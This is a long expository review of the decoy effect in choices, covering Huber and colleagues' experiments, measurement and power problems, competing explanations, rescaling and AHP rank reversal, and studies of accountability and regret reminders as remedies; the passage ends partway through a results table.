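# Reducing the decoy effect and related choice biases in people and AI systems: evidence on accountability, criteria set in advance, comparison format and delay

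## The decoy effect and the remedies proposed for it

The decoy effect is a shift in the choice between two good options when someone adds a third, inferior one. The added option, the decoy, is clearly worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, but adding it leads more people to pick the option that is clearly better than it. Psychologists and marketing researchers also call this the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect. Whoever draws up a shortlist can use the effect to influence the choice without hiding or misstating anything, and researchers have looked for ways to reduce it. Such attempts are called debiasing, which covers any change to the decision-maker, the instructions or the procedure meant to reduce a systematic error.

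### Two beers and a third

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) first demonstrated the decoy effect, using beer as one of its products. Suppose a shopper is comparing two six-packs and knows only their prices and their average quality ratings, out of 100, from a blind taste test. One costs $1.80 and is rated 50, and the other costs $2.60 and is rated 70. Neither is better on both price and quality, so the choice depends on whether 20 more points of quality are worth another 80 cents. The shopper then sees a third beer on the shelf.

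| Beer | Price | Quality rating | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1.80 | 50 | Target |
| Dear | $2.60 | 70 | Competitor |
| Added | $2.20 | 40 | Decoy |

The cheap beer costs less than the added beer and tastes better, so it dominates it. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The expensive beer does not dominate the added beer, which is 40 cents cheaper. Because only the cheap beer dominates the added beer, the cheap beer is the target, meaning the option that the decoy (the added beer) favours, and the expensive beer is its competitor. If the added beer had cost $3.00 and had a rating of 70, the expensive beer would have dominated it and become the target, with the cheap beer as the competitor.

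The effect conflicts with two principles of choice theory. One is regularity, the principle that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability of choosing an option already on it. If menu A is part of a larger menu B, then P(x; A) ≥ P(x; B) for any option x on both. In a hypothetical example, half of shoppers choose each beer when there are only two. When a decoy is added, 58% choose the cheap beer, 40% the expensive one and 2% the decoy. The cheap beer's share has risen by eight percentage points, which violates regularity.

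The independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stricter principle, which holds that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on which other options are present. In the invented example, the odds of cheap against dear move from 1:1 to 58:40, so this principle fails as well. It can also fail when regularity holds. If 10% of shoppers took the decoy, 48% the cheap beer and 42% the dear one, the odds would still have shifted towards the cheap beer, but neither original beer would have gained share.

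A few exceptions to regularity are easy to explain. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive entrée on the menu. If the restaurant adds a more expensive one, the entrée that used to be the most expensive becomes acceptable. The decoy effect is puzzling because a decoy can change the beer shopper's choice even if the shopper has no such rule about the full set of options.

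### The original experiment

Huber and colleagues had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had two attributes, and each menu had two or three options. Comparing groups of students, they found that the decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Regularity failed in 18 of the 24 comparisons.

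The target dominated all the decoys, but the size of the effect depended on which attributes the decoy was worse on. Decoys that matched the cheap beer on price and were worse only on quality, such as a $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, had the largest effect, adding 13 points. Decoys worse on both attributes, like the one in the table, added 8. Decoys worse only on the target's strong attribute, such as a $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, added 4, which was not statistically significant.

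The researchers also brought 93 of the students back two weeks later to choose again with the decoys removed. The effect was much smaller in this comparison, with the target getting 53% of choices without the decoy and 56% with it. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 cases, and in 69 of these they chose the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent. The result became only borderline significant when the researchers counted choices of the decoy against the target. They suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

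The effect violated regularity, the one general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet overturned. It also conflicted with marketing models, which assumed that a new product takes most of its sales from the products it resembles. A decoy usually resembles the target, yet makes people more likely to choose it. Theorists still treat the effect as something a model of choice should reproduce, and *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) is a recent example. Researchers dispute how often the effect appears outside tables of numbers, though *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) reports a similar bias in British wine purchases. Experimenters now test language models with decoy menus too.

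### Measuring the effect

The most direct way to measure the decoy effect follows the beer example. People choose from the pair and from the trio, and the effect is the rise in the target's share when the decoy is present. This design tests regularity directly. Its weakness is that adding the decoy also increases the number of options, so part of any shift could come from having three options to consider instead of two.

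Many recent experiments therefore leave out the two-option menu. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) explain the alternative in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*. Everyone chooses from three options, and the experimenter switches which of the two good ones the decoy favours, so that each is the target once. On one menu the third beer is the $2.20 one with a rating of 40, and on the other it is the $3.00 one with a rating of 70. If decoys have no influence, a general liking for cheap beer raises the target's share on one menu and lowers it by the same amount on the other. The target's average share is then 50%, and an average above that indicates a decoy effect.

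The target's share is the number of target choices divided by the total number of target and competitor choices, calculated for each menu and then averaged. Pooling choices across menus instead can create a false effect. In an example from Katsimpokis and colleagues, a participant picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times on one menu, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times on the other. The target's shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, indicating no effect. Pooling the choices gives the target 40 out of 75, or 53%.

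A reanalysis of five published data sets found that the shortcut made little difference for decoys in particular, because so few people choose a decoy that the two menus yield similar totals. Four of the five data sets showed the effect with or without the shortcut. But a relative share above 50% shows only that the odds of choosing one of the other two options over the other changed. To test regularity with two trios, the analyst has to include choices of the decoy in the denominator. On this stricter test, one of the four data sets examined gave no evidence of the effect.

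### Measuring a remedy

A remedy works if the decoy effect is smaller with it than without it. The decoy effect is a difference between two shares, so a remedy's effect is a difference between two such differences. The invented figures below show the target's share with and without the decoy, and with and without the remedy.

| | Without decoy | With decoy | Decoy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
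| Remedy | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The remedy's effect is 15 − 5 = 10 points. Comparing only the 65% and 55% in the middle column can mislead, because an instruction that makes people care more about quality, regardless of which beers are offered, could produce the same two figures without reducing the decoy effect. For example, the cheap beer's share might fall to 40% without the decoy and 55% with it, which is still a decoy effect of 15 points. Switching the decoy between the two beers largely avoids this problem, because a general change in taste cancels out across the two menus.

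A difference between differences, which statisticians call an interaction, is also hard to estimate precisely, because each of the four shares in the table has its own sampling error and the errors accumulate. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows that with the same total number of participants, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of a simple comparison between two halves of the sample. The interaction is usually smaller as well. Here it is 10 points, compared with 15 for the bias itself.

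An 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. A choice between two equally popular options has a standard deviation of about 0.5. With n people in each condition, the standard error of the plain decoy effect is 0.5 × √(2/n), so detecting a 15-point effect takes roughly 175 people in each of two conditions, or 350 altogether. The standard error of the difference between the two decoy effects is 0.5 × √(4/n), so detecting a 10-point difference takes about 784 people in each of four conditions. That comes to more than 3,100 people, about nine times as many as for the plain effect.

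Simonsohn reached the same rule in a post on the statistics blog Data Colada. Even if a remedy eliminates the effect, a study of the remedy needs twice as many people per condition as a study of the effect. If the remedy removes 70% of the effect, it needs four times as many per condition. The study of the remedy also has twice as many conditions, so if the original experiment had 100 participants in total, the new one needs 800.

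Psychologists seldom recruit on that scale. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) examined 159 studies from influential journals and found that their median power, the chance of detecting an interaction of typical size, was 18%. A small study that finds no benefit from a remedy is therefore weak evidence that the remedy fails. If it does find a benefit, it probably exaggerates the size. In Gelman's simulation of a test with 10% power, the statistically significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect.

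Researchers also make a mistake when they find a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in the other, and conclude from this that the groups differ. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons why underpowered studies seem to succeed. With 175 people per condition, the hypothetical remedy would usually leave an insignificant decoy effect of about 5 points. A careless author would then report that the remedy had eliminated the bias, although a third of it remained. Having the same people choose under several conditions increases power, and Sommet and colleagues estimate a 75% gain from a design that partly does this.

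### The remedies as procedures

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. In a typical experiment, people learn before choosing that they will have to justify, in an interview or in writing, either how they decided (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies accountability, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgment, and that the useful kind starts before the decision and involves a respected audience whose views are unknown. Regret priming is a similar method with no outside audience, in which people read a reminder before choosing that they may later regret the choice.

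Pre-commitment to criteria means stating what counts, and how much, before seeing the options. A shopper might write down that a point of quality is worth 5 cents. The 20-point gap between the beers is then worth $1.00, more than the 80 cents it costs, so the more expensive beer is the better choice with or without a decoy. At 3 cents a point, the gap is worth only 60 cents, and the cheaper beer is better. Part of the case for this remedy comes from research on hiring. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found that people filling gender-stereotyped jobs redefined the requirements to fit whatever credentials the applicant of the desired gender had, and that committing to criteria before learning the applicant's gender eliminated the discrimination. They studied discrimination, so their result applies to decoys only by analogy.

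An evaluator using structured criteria scores every option in the same way on a fixed list of attributes. A rubric is a written version that defines each score level, so that two evaluators would mean the same thing by a 4 out of 5 for experience. The evaluator can score the options side by side (joint evaluation) or one at a time without seeing the others (separate evaluation).

In pairwise comparison, people judge options two at a time and build the final choice or ranking from those judgments. Huber and colleagues pointed out that a full round of comparisons can help the target, even though the direct comparison between target and competitor leaves out the decoy. If wins among the three beers are counted separately for each attribute, the cheap beer gets three, beating the decoy on price and quality and the expensive beer on price. The expensive beer gets two, beating each of the others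 on quality alone. If the decoy is removed before the round begins, the other two beers have one win each.

In the delay remedy, people see the options, wait for a set time and then decide. The wait may be a few minutes in a laboratory or a night at home. Versions differ in whether people can look at the options again and whether they write down a provisional choice first.

### Less bias and better choices

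A coin toss between the two good beers would abolish the decoy effect. Nobody would recommend it as a way of choosing beer. Reducing a bias and improving decisions are different achievements, and the standard decoy experiment measures only the former. As Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, observe, experimenters usually make the target and the competitor about equally valuable. Anyone who avoids the decoy has then chosen well, whichever of the two they take. (An individual shopper may of course have a firm preference and lose by abandoning it, but the usual data cannot reveal this.)

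Farmer and colleagues therefore ran decoy experiments in which one option really was better. Participants chose among gambles, and the better gamble was the one with the higher expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. For example, a 20% chance of 70 points has an expected value of 14, against 11 for a 44% chance of 25 points. Decoys still shifted choices when the gap was 3 points, as in this example, but the researchers found no significant effect at gaps of 6 and 9 points. In a later experiment with gambles described in sentences, the effect persisted when one gamble's expected value was 20% higher than the other's, but disappeared when it was four times as high. Decoys can therefore lead people to choose a worse option, but mostly when the better option is only modestly better.

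They also give a reason why attending to a decoy might be sensible. Suppose someone can see which gamble has the better odds and which has the larger prize, but is unsure which is worth more when odds and prize are multiplied. That person can still be certain that the target beats the decoy. This leaves three possible rankings, with the competitor last, in the middle or first. The target beats the competitor in two of them, so if the rankings are equally likely, the target has a two-thirds chance of being the better bet.

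This argument assumes that the three options are drawn from a common environment. It is much less convincing when a seller has chosen the third option to make the target look better, which is the use Huber and colleagues had in mind for marketing. Even so, it makes remedies harder to evaluate. A remedy that weakens the decoy's effect will cause more mistakes on menus where the target is the better option and prevent mistakes on menus where it is the worse one. An experiment needs both kinds of menu to show that a remedy improves choices.

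## What theories of the decoy effect predict about each remedy

Researchers have four main explanations of the decoy effect. The decoy may change how good the other options' prices or ratings look, change how much weight people give to each attribute, give people a reason to choose the target, or make the target win easily when people compare the options two at a time. A remedy that blocks one of these processes can have no effect on another or even strengthen it, so the explanations predict that different remedies will work.

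### Shifts in perceived value

Huber and colleagues borrowed their explanation from research on perception. People judge a value partly by its place in the range they can see. With only two beers on the shelf, quality runs from 50 to 70 and the cheap beer is at the bottom. Adding a third beer rated 40, called a range decoy, stretches the range to 30 points. The 20-point gap between the original beers then covers only two thirds of the range, so the cheap beer's weakness looks less serious. A frequency decoy works by filling a gap. A third beer at $2.20 falls between the original prices of $1.80 and $2.60, which may make the 80-cent difference seem bigger.

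If stretching the quality range and filling the price gap both strengthen the decoy effect, a decoy that does both should have the largest effect. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, however, decoys that only stretched the range had a larger effect than decoys that did both.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, is a related explanation that Hedgcock and Rao (2009) list separately. Suppose the shopper takes the cheap beer as a reference point because it clearly beats the decoy. Switching to the expensive beer now means losing 80 cents and gaining 20 points of quality. If that was an even trade before, and losses count double, the shopper now needs a gain of 40 points to make up for the 80 cents.

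According to Xu's *An examination of the effect of asymmetrically dominated decoys on consumer choice* (2008), most of the evidence supports some shift in perceived value. For example, Ariely and Wallsten left one of the target's attribute values blank and asked people to fill in a value that would make the target and competitor equally attractive. The answers shifted with the decoy, as this explanation predicts. In Xu's own mail survey of New Zealand residents, which covered five products, ratings of attribute values depended on which brand the decoy favoured. However, only one of the four types of decoy had a clear effect compared with ratings made without a decoy, and each product had only about 50 respondents.

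The role of the range is less certain. *Comparison-induced decoy effects* describes a version of the effect with a single attribute, and so no trade-off. Range-frequency theory, the account of perception that Huber and colleagues borrowed, could not explain this result. A theory in which comparing two values distorts how people see them explained it better.

### Shifts in weight

Under the weight explanation, the decoy changes how much each attribute counts but not the perceived values. In the version researchers usually test, widening the range of quality makes quality matter less, so price matters more and the cheap beer gains. A frequency decoy that adds a price in the middle also helps the cheap beer, by making price matter more.

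Wedell and Pettibone tested this in 1996 with 158 students and 20 kinds of product and service, in an experiment that Xu describes. The students rated the importance of each attribute and the attractiveness of the options. They gave an attribute significantly more weight when a decoy stretched its range, the opposite of what the explanation requires. In the beer example, the extra weight would go to quality, which would favor the expensive beer. Frequency decoys did not significantly affect the weights. Ratings of the attribute values did shift in a way that could produce the decoy effect.

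Other experiments found the same reversal. When Ariely and Wallsten had 60 students divide 100 points of importance among the attributes, the students again gave more weight to the attribute whose range had increased. *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) found the same pattern in choices between gambles, along with a decoy effect that was smaller than earlier work had suggested.

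Bonaccio and Reeve argued in 2006 that researchers had misread the original theory, and that a more variable attribute should gain weight. The second claim fits the ratings, but on their account only frequency decoys should work, and range decoys had the largest effect in the original experiment. Neither their own study of 163 students nor Xu's survey supported their version.

The weight explanation still has some support from less standard cases. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009) studied decoys that disappear before the final choice, such as a hotel room that turns out to be unavailable, and Hedgcock and Rao cite that study as evidence for shifting weights. Hiring experiments in Behavioral Scientist's *Want to Debias Hiring?* suggested that adding a candidate drew attention towards either aptitude or attitude. When the researchers told evaluators that the firm cared more about attitude, adding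 a brilliant but unpleasant candidate improved the ratings of a competent, cold one. The added candidate was apparently more able than the cold one, though, so was not strictly a decoy. Wedell and Pettibone's result is a better guide to ordinary dominated decoys.

### A reason to choose the target

Simonson proposed in 1989 that people choose the target partly because they can justify it to themselves and others. A shopper who cannot decide whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents can still see that the cheap beer beats the decoy on both price and quality. That is a reason to buy the cheap beer, and the shopper has no similar reason to buy the expensive one. It is a weak reason, because beating the decoy does not make the cheap beer better than the expensive one.

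Xu asked respondents how easily they could justify choosing each brand and how much criticism they would expect from their peers for it. With range decoys, the cheaper brand's average justifiability rating was 5.81 when the decoy favoured its rival and 6.46 when the decoy favoured it, while expected criticism fell from 4.39 to 3.67. The more expensive brand showed no significant change on either measure, and comparisons with menus that had no decoy gave only limited support for these effects.

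### Repeated comparisons

In the remaining explanation, a preference builds up over time. *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys* (Pettibone, 2012) describes two such computer models, decision field theory and the leaky competing accumulator. In both, a person compares the options on one attribute, then shifts attention to another, and each comparison raises or lowers the support for each option. The target gains support at the expense of both the decoy and the competitor until the preference settles.

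People may also compare some pairs more often than others. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that many explanations assume people compare the decoy with the target because the two are similar, and that the target looks better by contrast. A simple model in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) instead gives each option one vote for every rival it beats and none for a tie. If the target and competitor tie and only the target clearly beats the decoy, the target wins by one vote to none. If the competitor also clearly beats the decoy, each gets one vote and the effect disappears. The model can also give extra votes to pairs that people compare more often.

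If people simply notice a dominated option and use it as a shortcut, the decoy effect should be at least as strong under time pressure. Pettibone found no significant effect when people saw the options for two seconds, and the largest effect when they saw them for eight. This result favours gradual comparison over a shortcut, although shifts in perceived value might also take a few seconds to develop.

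### Predictions for the remedies

All four explanations predict that the effect will disappear if people compare the target and competitor afresh with the decoy removed. Their predictions differ for remedies that keep the decoy among the options. The table gives the prediction that follows most directly from each explanation. Its pairwise column assumes that people compare every pair of options, including the pairs that contain the decoy.

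| Explanation | Accountability | Criteria set in advance | Pairwise comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived values shift | Little change | Fixed weights alone fail; fixing the worth of each attribute level works | Smaller effect if people judge each pair afresh | No change while the decoy is in view |
| Weights shift | Little change, unless people must defend their weights | Fixed weights work | Smaller effect if the weights reset for each pair | No change while the decoy is in view |
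| The decoy supplies a reason | Larger effect if the audience will accept the reason | Smaller effect, unless the criteria leave a near-tie | Same or larger effect | Smaller effect only if people find a better reason |
| Comparisons build support | Larger effect if people compare for longer | Fixed weights alone fail; a total score for each option works | Same or larger effect | Larger effect over the first seconds, then no change |

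If the decoy distorts how people value the options, accountability should do little, because people would sincerely justify their choice with the values they perceive. If people are instead looking for reasons to choose an option, accountability could increase the decoy effect, because they need a reason to give their audience and the decoy provides one. Simonson's experiments did find a larger effect among people who expected to justify their choices. Reminding people that they may regret their choice might reduce the effect, if they are less easily satisfied by weak reasons when they have only themselves to convince.

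Fixing criteria in advance best distinguishes the weight explanation from the value explanation. A shopper can decide that price and quality count equally and still see the cheap beer's rating as less bad once a worse beer appears. Deciding that each point of quality is worth 5 cents prevents this, because it fixes the value of the 20-point gap as well as the weight. Highhouse (1996), in *Context-Dependent Selection*, found that the decoy effect survived when the experiment set the weights beforehand. In Carlson and Bond (2006), *Improving Preference Assessment*, the effect disappeared among people who had first seen or listed possible attribute levels, although their importance weights were no different from other people's. Both results favour the value explanation.

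The predictions for delay depend on what people do while they wait. The comparison models describe the first few seconds of looking at a menu, and Pettibone's result gives no reason to think a night's sleep would enlarge the effect further. If people forget the decoy overnight and judge the other two options afresh, perceived values and weights could both return to normal. If they remember only that the cheap beer was "the clear winner", the delay will not reduce the effect.

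More than one explanation may be right, depending on the procedure. In three experiments reported in *The Effects of Decoys on Preference Shifts* (Park and Kim, 2005), the decoy worked by providing a justification when people stated a preference straight after reading about the products. It then had an effect only if the target beat it and the competitor did not. When people evaluated each product individually before choosing, the decoy worked by changing the value they gave to attributes. In that case it had an effect even if it was clearly worse than both other options or came from an entirely different product category. Scoring options separately might therefore remove the easy justification but let the decoy change how people value attributes instead.

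### Fixed weights on a moving scale

A scoring sheet can reproduce this shift in values without any human error. Suppose option A scores 80 and 40 out of 100 on two equally important attributes, and option B scores 40 and 80. The decoy scores 70 and 30, so A dominates it but B does not. On the original scores, A and B both average 60, whether or not the decoy is included.

Many scoring sheets rescale each attribute so that the best option present gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

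rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Without the decoy, A scores 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second, and B scores 0 and 1, so they tie at 0.5. Adding the decoy leaves the range of the first attribute at 40 to 80 but widens the range of the second to 30 to 80. A's score on the second attribute rises from 0 to (40 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.2, while B's stays at 1.

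| Option | First attribute, rescaled | Second attribute, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B (competitor) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Decoy | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

A now leads by 0.6 to 0.5, although the weights and original scores are unchanged. The worse the decoy, the more it helps A. If the decoy scored 0 on the second attribute, A would get 0.5 there and average 0.75.

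The sheet can also rank the worse option first. Suppose B scores 60 on the first attribute instead of 40, so its average on the original scale is 70 and A's is 60. Without the decoy, they still tie at 0.5 after rescaling, because each is best on one attribute and worst on the other. With the decoy, A again wins 0.6 to 0.5.

One solution is to set fixed ends for the scale, such as 0 and 100, before seeing the options. Another is to adjust the weights whenever the range changes. In the original example, the two ranges with the decoy are 40 and 50 points, so the weights should be 40/90 and 50/90. A then scores (40 × 1 + 50 × 0.2) ÷ 90 = 0.556, and B scores (50 × 1) ÷ 90 = 0.556, which restores the tie. Wedell and Pettibone's students adjusted in this direction when they gave more weight to a stretched attribute. A scoring sheet would prevent this correction if it rescaled to the options present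 but kept the weights fixed.

### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

A decoy can still affect the result when options are scored in pairs. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, propose that the brain values options by comparing them in pairs, one attribute at a time, and show that this produces the decoy effect. In the simplest version of such a rule, an option's score on an attribute is divided by the pair's total. Suppose A scores 80 and 40 on two attributes, B scores 40 and 80, and the decoy scores 70 and 30. A and B each get 80/120 + 40/120 = 1 from their comparison with each other. Against the decoy, A gets 80/150 + 40/70 = 1.105 and B gets 40/110 + 80/110 = 1.091, so the decoy gives A a small lead.

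Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a formal decision method. A committee using it compares the options two at a time on each criterion and states how many times better one is than the other. The method converts these judgments into numbers called priorities, which add up to 1 across the options on each criterion. The committee compares the criteria in the same way to obtain their weights, and an option's final score is the weighted sum of its priorities.

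Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), adding an option can reverse the order of existing ones, a problem called rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) explains that the standard version of AHP, called the distributive mode, divides the priorities among all the options. Adding even a dominated option therefore changes every share. Wedley (2004) adds that adding a copy of an existing option, or removing a criterion on which all the options are equal, can also cause rank reversal.

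For instance, suppose the committee's judgments in the example above match the original scores exactly, so that A is twice as good as B on the first attribute and half as good on the second. Without the decoy, A and B tie at 0.5. The decoy takes 70/190, or 37%, of the priority on the first attribute but only 30/150, or 20%, on the second. A loses more because it relies on the first attribute, and the totals become 0.344 for A and 0.372 for B.

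| Scoring method | A and B without decoy | A and B with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale, 0 to 100 | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Rescaled to the range present | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| AHP, share of the total | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.344 and 0.372 |
| AHP, share of the best score | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

Here the decoy helps the competitor, the reverse of the usual effect in people. If A's first score were 82 instead of 80, A would lead by 0.503 to 0.497 without the decoy and lose by 0.347 to 0.371 with it. The committee could reach this result with perfectly consistent judgments and without changing its mind about A and B.

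The last row of the table uses the ideal mode, which divides each score by the best score on that criterion. A dominated option cannot raise the best score on any criterion, so adding one leaves the other options' scores unchanged. In *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) point to this mode as the way to preserve rank, but accept that ranks can change when the method measures options relative to each other.

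Saaty and Vargas had earlier argued that rank reversal is not always a fault. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty says that a decision method should handle both cases where the order should stay the same and cases where it should change, such as when scarcity matters. A museum might prefer a landscape to a portrait because it owns no landscapes, then change its mind when someone offers it two more. Even if the extra landscapes are inferior, they make landscapes less scarce.

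Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call rank reversal the best known and most cited drawback of the AHP, and note that it contradicts the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Saaty's defence works when the value of an option depends on what else is available. It does not justify using the distributive mode by default, because that mode changes the shares even when scarcity is irrelevant, as when a shop adds a third beer without making the other two scarcer.

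### When a decoy carries information

Scarcity and uncertainty are both reasons to respond to an added option. Farmer and colleagues argue that the target is more likely to be the better bet because it is certain to beat at least one other option. Their argument concerns how the options rank, but people can also learn about the market from a decoy. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a theory by Wernerfelt, later developed with Prelec and Zettelmeyer, in which shoppers do not know exactly which attribute values they want but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. They use the options on offer to infer what others like and what the market contains.

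The theory was meant to explain the compromise effect, the tendency to choose a middle option, but the reasoning also applies to some decoys. Suppose a shopper wants a beer of average quality but has no idea what the ratings mean. If the shelf has only beers rated 50 and 70, neither is obviously average. Adding one rated 40 puts the beer rated 50 in the middle, so choosing it is sensible as long as the shelf is a fair sample of the market.

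Dominated products are poor evidence of other people's tastes, because few people buy them. They may still show how low quality can go, unless the shop stocked them to steer the choice. The informational account also predicts that people who already know the market will pay less attention to the decoy. A shopper who has looked up the ratings of fifty beers can already tell a high rating from a low one, and has little to learn from a third bottle on the shelf. Carlson and Bond's result fits this prediction, although their own explanation is that people had already formed opinions of the attribute levels before they saw the options.

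## Experiments on accountability and anticipated regret

If a decoy works by giving people a reason to choose the target, accountability should make that reason more valuable. In the experiments that tested this, accountability never clearly reduced the decoy effect, and in some it made the effect larger. One team also reminded people that they might regret their choice, and this reduced the effect.

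### Choices in front of the class

Simonson (1989) began *Choice Based on Reasons* with a pilot study of 147 marketing students. He told one group that the class would evaluate their choices individually and might ask for a justification, and he promised the other group confidentiality. The decoy effect was significantly larger among the students who expected to be evaluated.

His main study had 372 students at three universities. The accountable students printed their names on the questionnaire and initialled each page of choices. They expected a booklet to list everyone's choices by name for the class to evaluate. The other students left their names off. The study tested the decoy effect with choices of beer and cars. Each student saw either the two good options alone or the same two with a decoy that favoured one of them.

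| Option | Confidential, no decoy | Confidential, decoy favours it | Accountable, no decoy | Accountable, decoy favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap beer ($1.90, quality 65) | 36% | 42% | 27% | 44% |
| Dear beer ($2.80, quality 75) | 64% | 67% | 73% | 87% |
| Smooth car (ride 83, 24 mpg) | 33% | 59% | 44% | 65% |
| Economical car (ride 73, 33 mpg) | 67% | 69% | 56% | 83% |

On average, the decoy raised the target's share by 9 percentage points among students whose choices were confidential and by 20 points among those held accountable. The smooth car was an exception, gaining 26 points when choices were confidential and 21 when students were accountable. Such exceptions are unsurprising, because each percentage comes from only about 62 students if Simonson divided them evenly. With groups of that size, the difference between the two decoy effects for any one option has a standard error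 of about 12 points.

In his own test, Simonson pooled the choices. When converted to odds, his estimates show that dominating a decoy multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 among students whose choices were confidential and 5.0 among those held accountable. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but the test treated each student's several choices as separate observations, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

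The threat of having to justify a choice was also mild. On a scale from 0 to 10, the accountable students rated their chance of having to do so at 4.2, compared with 2.2 in the other group. The gap was smaller outside Simonson's own university. A more convincing threat might have had a larger effect.

Accountable students also tried to guess what their classmates would admire. Accountability raised the expensive beer's share by 20 points when that beer was the target, but raised the cheap beer's share by only 2 points when the cheap beer was the target. Simonson suggests that many students expected the class to think better of someone who bought the higher-quality beer. Even without a decoy, more of the accountable students chose the expensive beer.

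Simonson then asked 100 psychology students to predict how the marketing class would react to particular choices. The students expected an option to attract less criticism and be easier to justify when it dominated another available option, even after he controlled for how good the option looked without the decoy.

In a final study, 21 graduate students thought aloud while making decisions, and they chose the target in 68 of 82. In 41 of those 68, the student did not start by declaring one attribute more important. These 41 decisions were laborious, with more than two thirds of their transcripts longer than the median, compared with 18% when students chose something other than the target. Only 39% of the 41 choices matched the importance ratings the student had given earlier.

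For example, one student had rated distance 10 and variety 4 when choosing a supermarket, and at first picked the nearest. The student then noticed that one of the other two supermarkets beat the third on both distance and variety, and switched to the better of those two. More thought did not protect this student from the decoy. Telling people to think harder may therefore help little if they use the extra time to find the same weak reason, that one option beats another.

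### Justifying the process or the result

Simonson's students expected to defend their choices but were not told whether the class would care about their reasoning or the product they picked. Slaughter, Bagger and Li separated process accountability from outcome accountability in *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions* (2006). Their participants acted as managers choosing a salesperson, either alone or in groups that discussed the applicants.

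The decoy effect appeared for both individuals and groups, but only when people knew they would have to justify how they had decided, a requirement called process accountability. Earlier experiments had found decoy effects in hiring without this requirement, so the lack of an effect in the other conditions is surprising and may partly reflect chance. Even so, process accountability did not prevent the effect, though it is the kind of accountability psychologists usually recommend.

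The process and outcome groups differed in more than the type of accountability. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), participants who had to justify their process did not know what the evaluators regarded as a good procedure. Those accountable for the outcome had a clearer standard, based on the judgments of supposed experts, and could earn a bonus for the best result. The bonus or the clearer standard might have weakened the decoy effect in the outcome group, rather than process accountability strengthening it in the process group.

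These experiments usually combine explaining a decision with being judged on it, but Simonson and Nowlis (2000) examined the two separately in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*. They propose that people who have to give reasons choose among reasons rather than options. When they had to explain their choices, buyers with a strong need for uniqueness, meaning a wish to stand apart from others, tended to pick unconventional reasons and make unconventional choices in decisions such as whether to switch to a brand on sale or take a compromise option. These buyers chose more conventionally when they expected other people to evaluate them.

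Writing down reasons that nobody will judge may therefore have a different effect from defending a choice in front of a panel. The evidence that this difference matters for the decoy effect is indirect.

### A reminder about regret

Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, asked whether people accept weaker reasons when they have to satisfy others rather than themselves. In their first experiment, 62 business students imagined choosing among three jobs. The first job scored 83 out of 100 for interest and 34 out of 50 for promotion prospects, and the second scored 74 and 43. The third was a decoy that scored either 80 and 34, to favour the first job, or 71 and 43, to favour the second.

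Before seeing the jobs, 39 of the students read a short warning that the job they picked might not suit them and that they could end up regretting it and "wishing you had picked one of the other jobs". The other 23 students read no warning. Nobody chose the decoy. In the control group, 20 of 23 students (87%) chose the target, compared with 24 of 39 (61.5%) in the warning group, a significant difference.

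Because the decoy favoured each job for about half the students, a target share of 50% would mean no decoy effect. Connolly and colleagues found that the 61.5% share was not significantly above 50%, and described the effect as eliminated. But with 39 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 77%, so a substantial effect could have remained. They also call for caution because the sample was small and the control group's 87% was unusually high.

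Their second experiment had 242 students and added an accountable group. Some students chose a job for themselves, and others recommended a candidate for plant manager. In both tasks, one option scored 5 out of 9 on the first attribute and 80 out of 100 on the second, and its competitor scored 7 and 66. The accountable students expected to write a short essay explaining how they decided, which a graduate student would evaluate. They also learned that the researchers would interview some participants.

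| Task | Control | Accountable | Regret warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 27 of 41 (66%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
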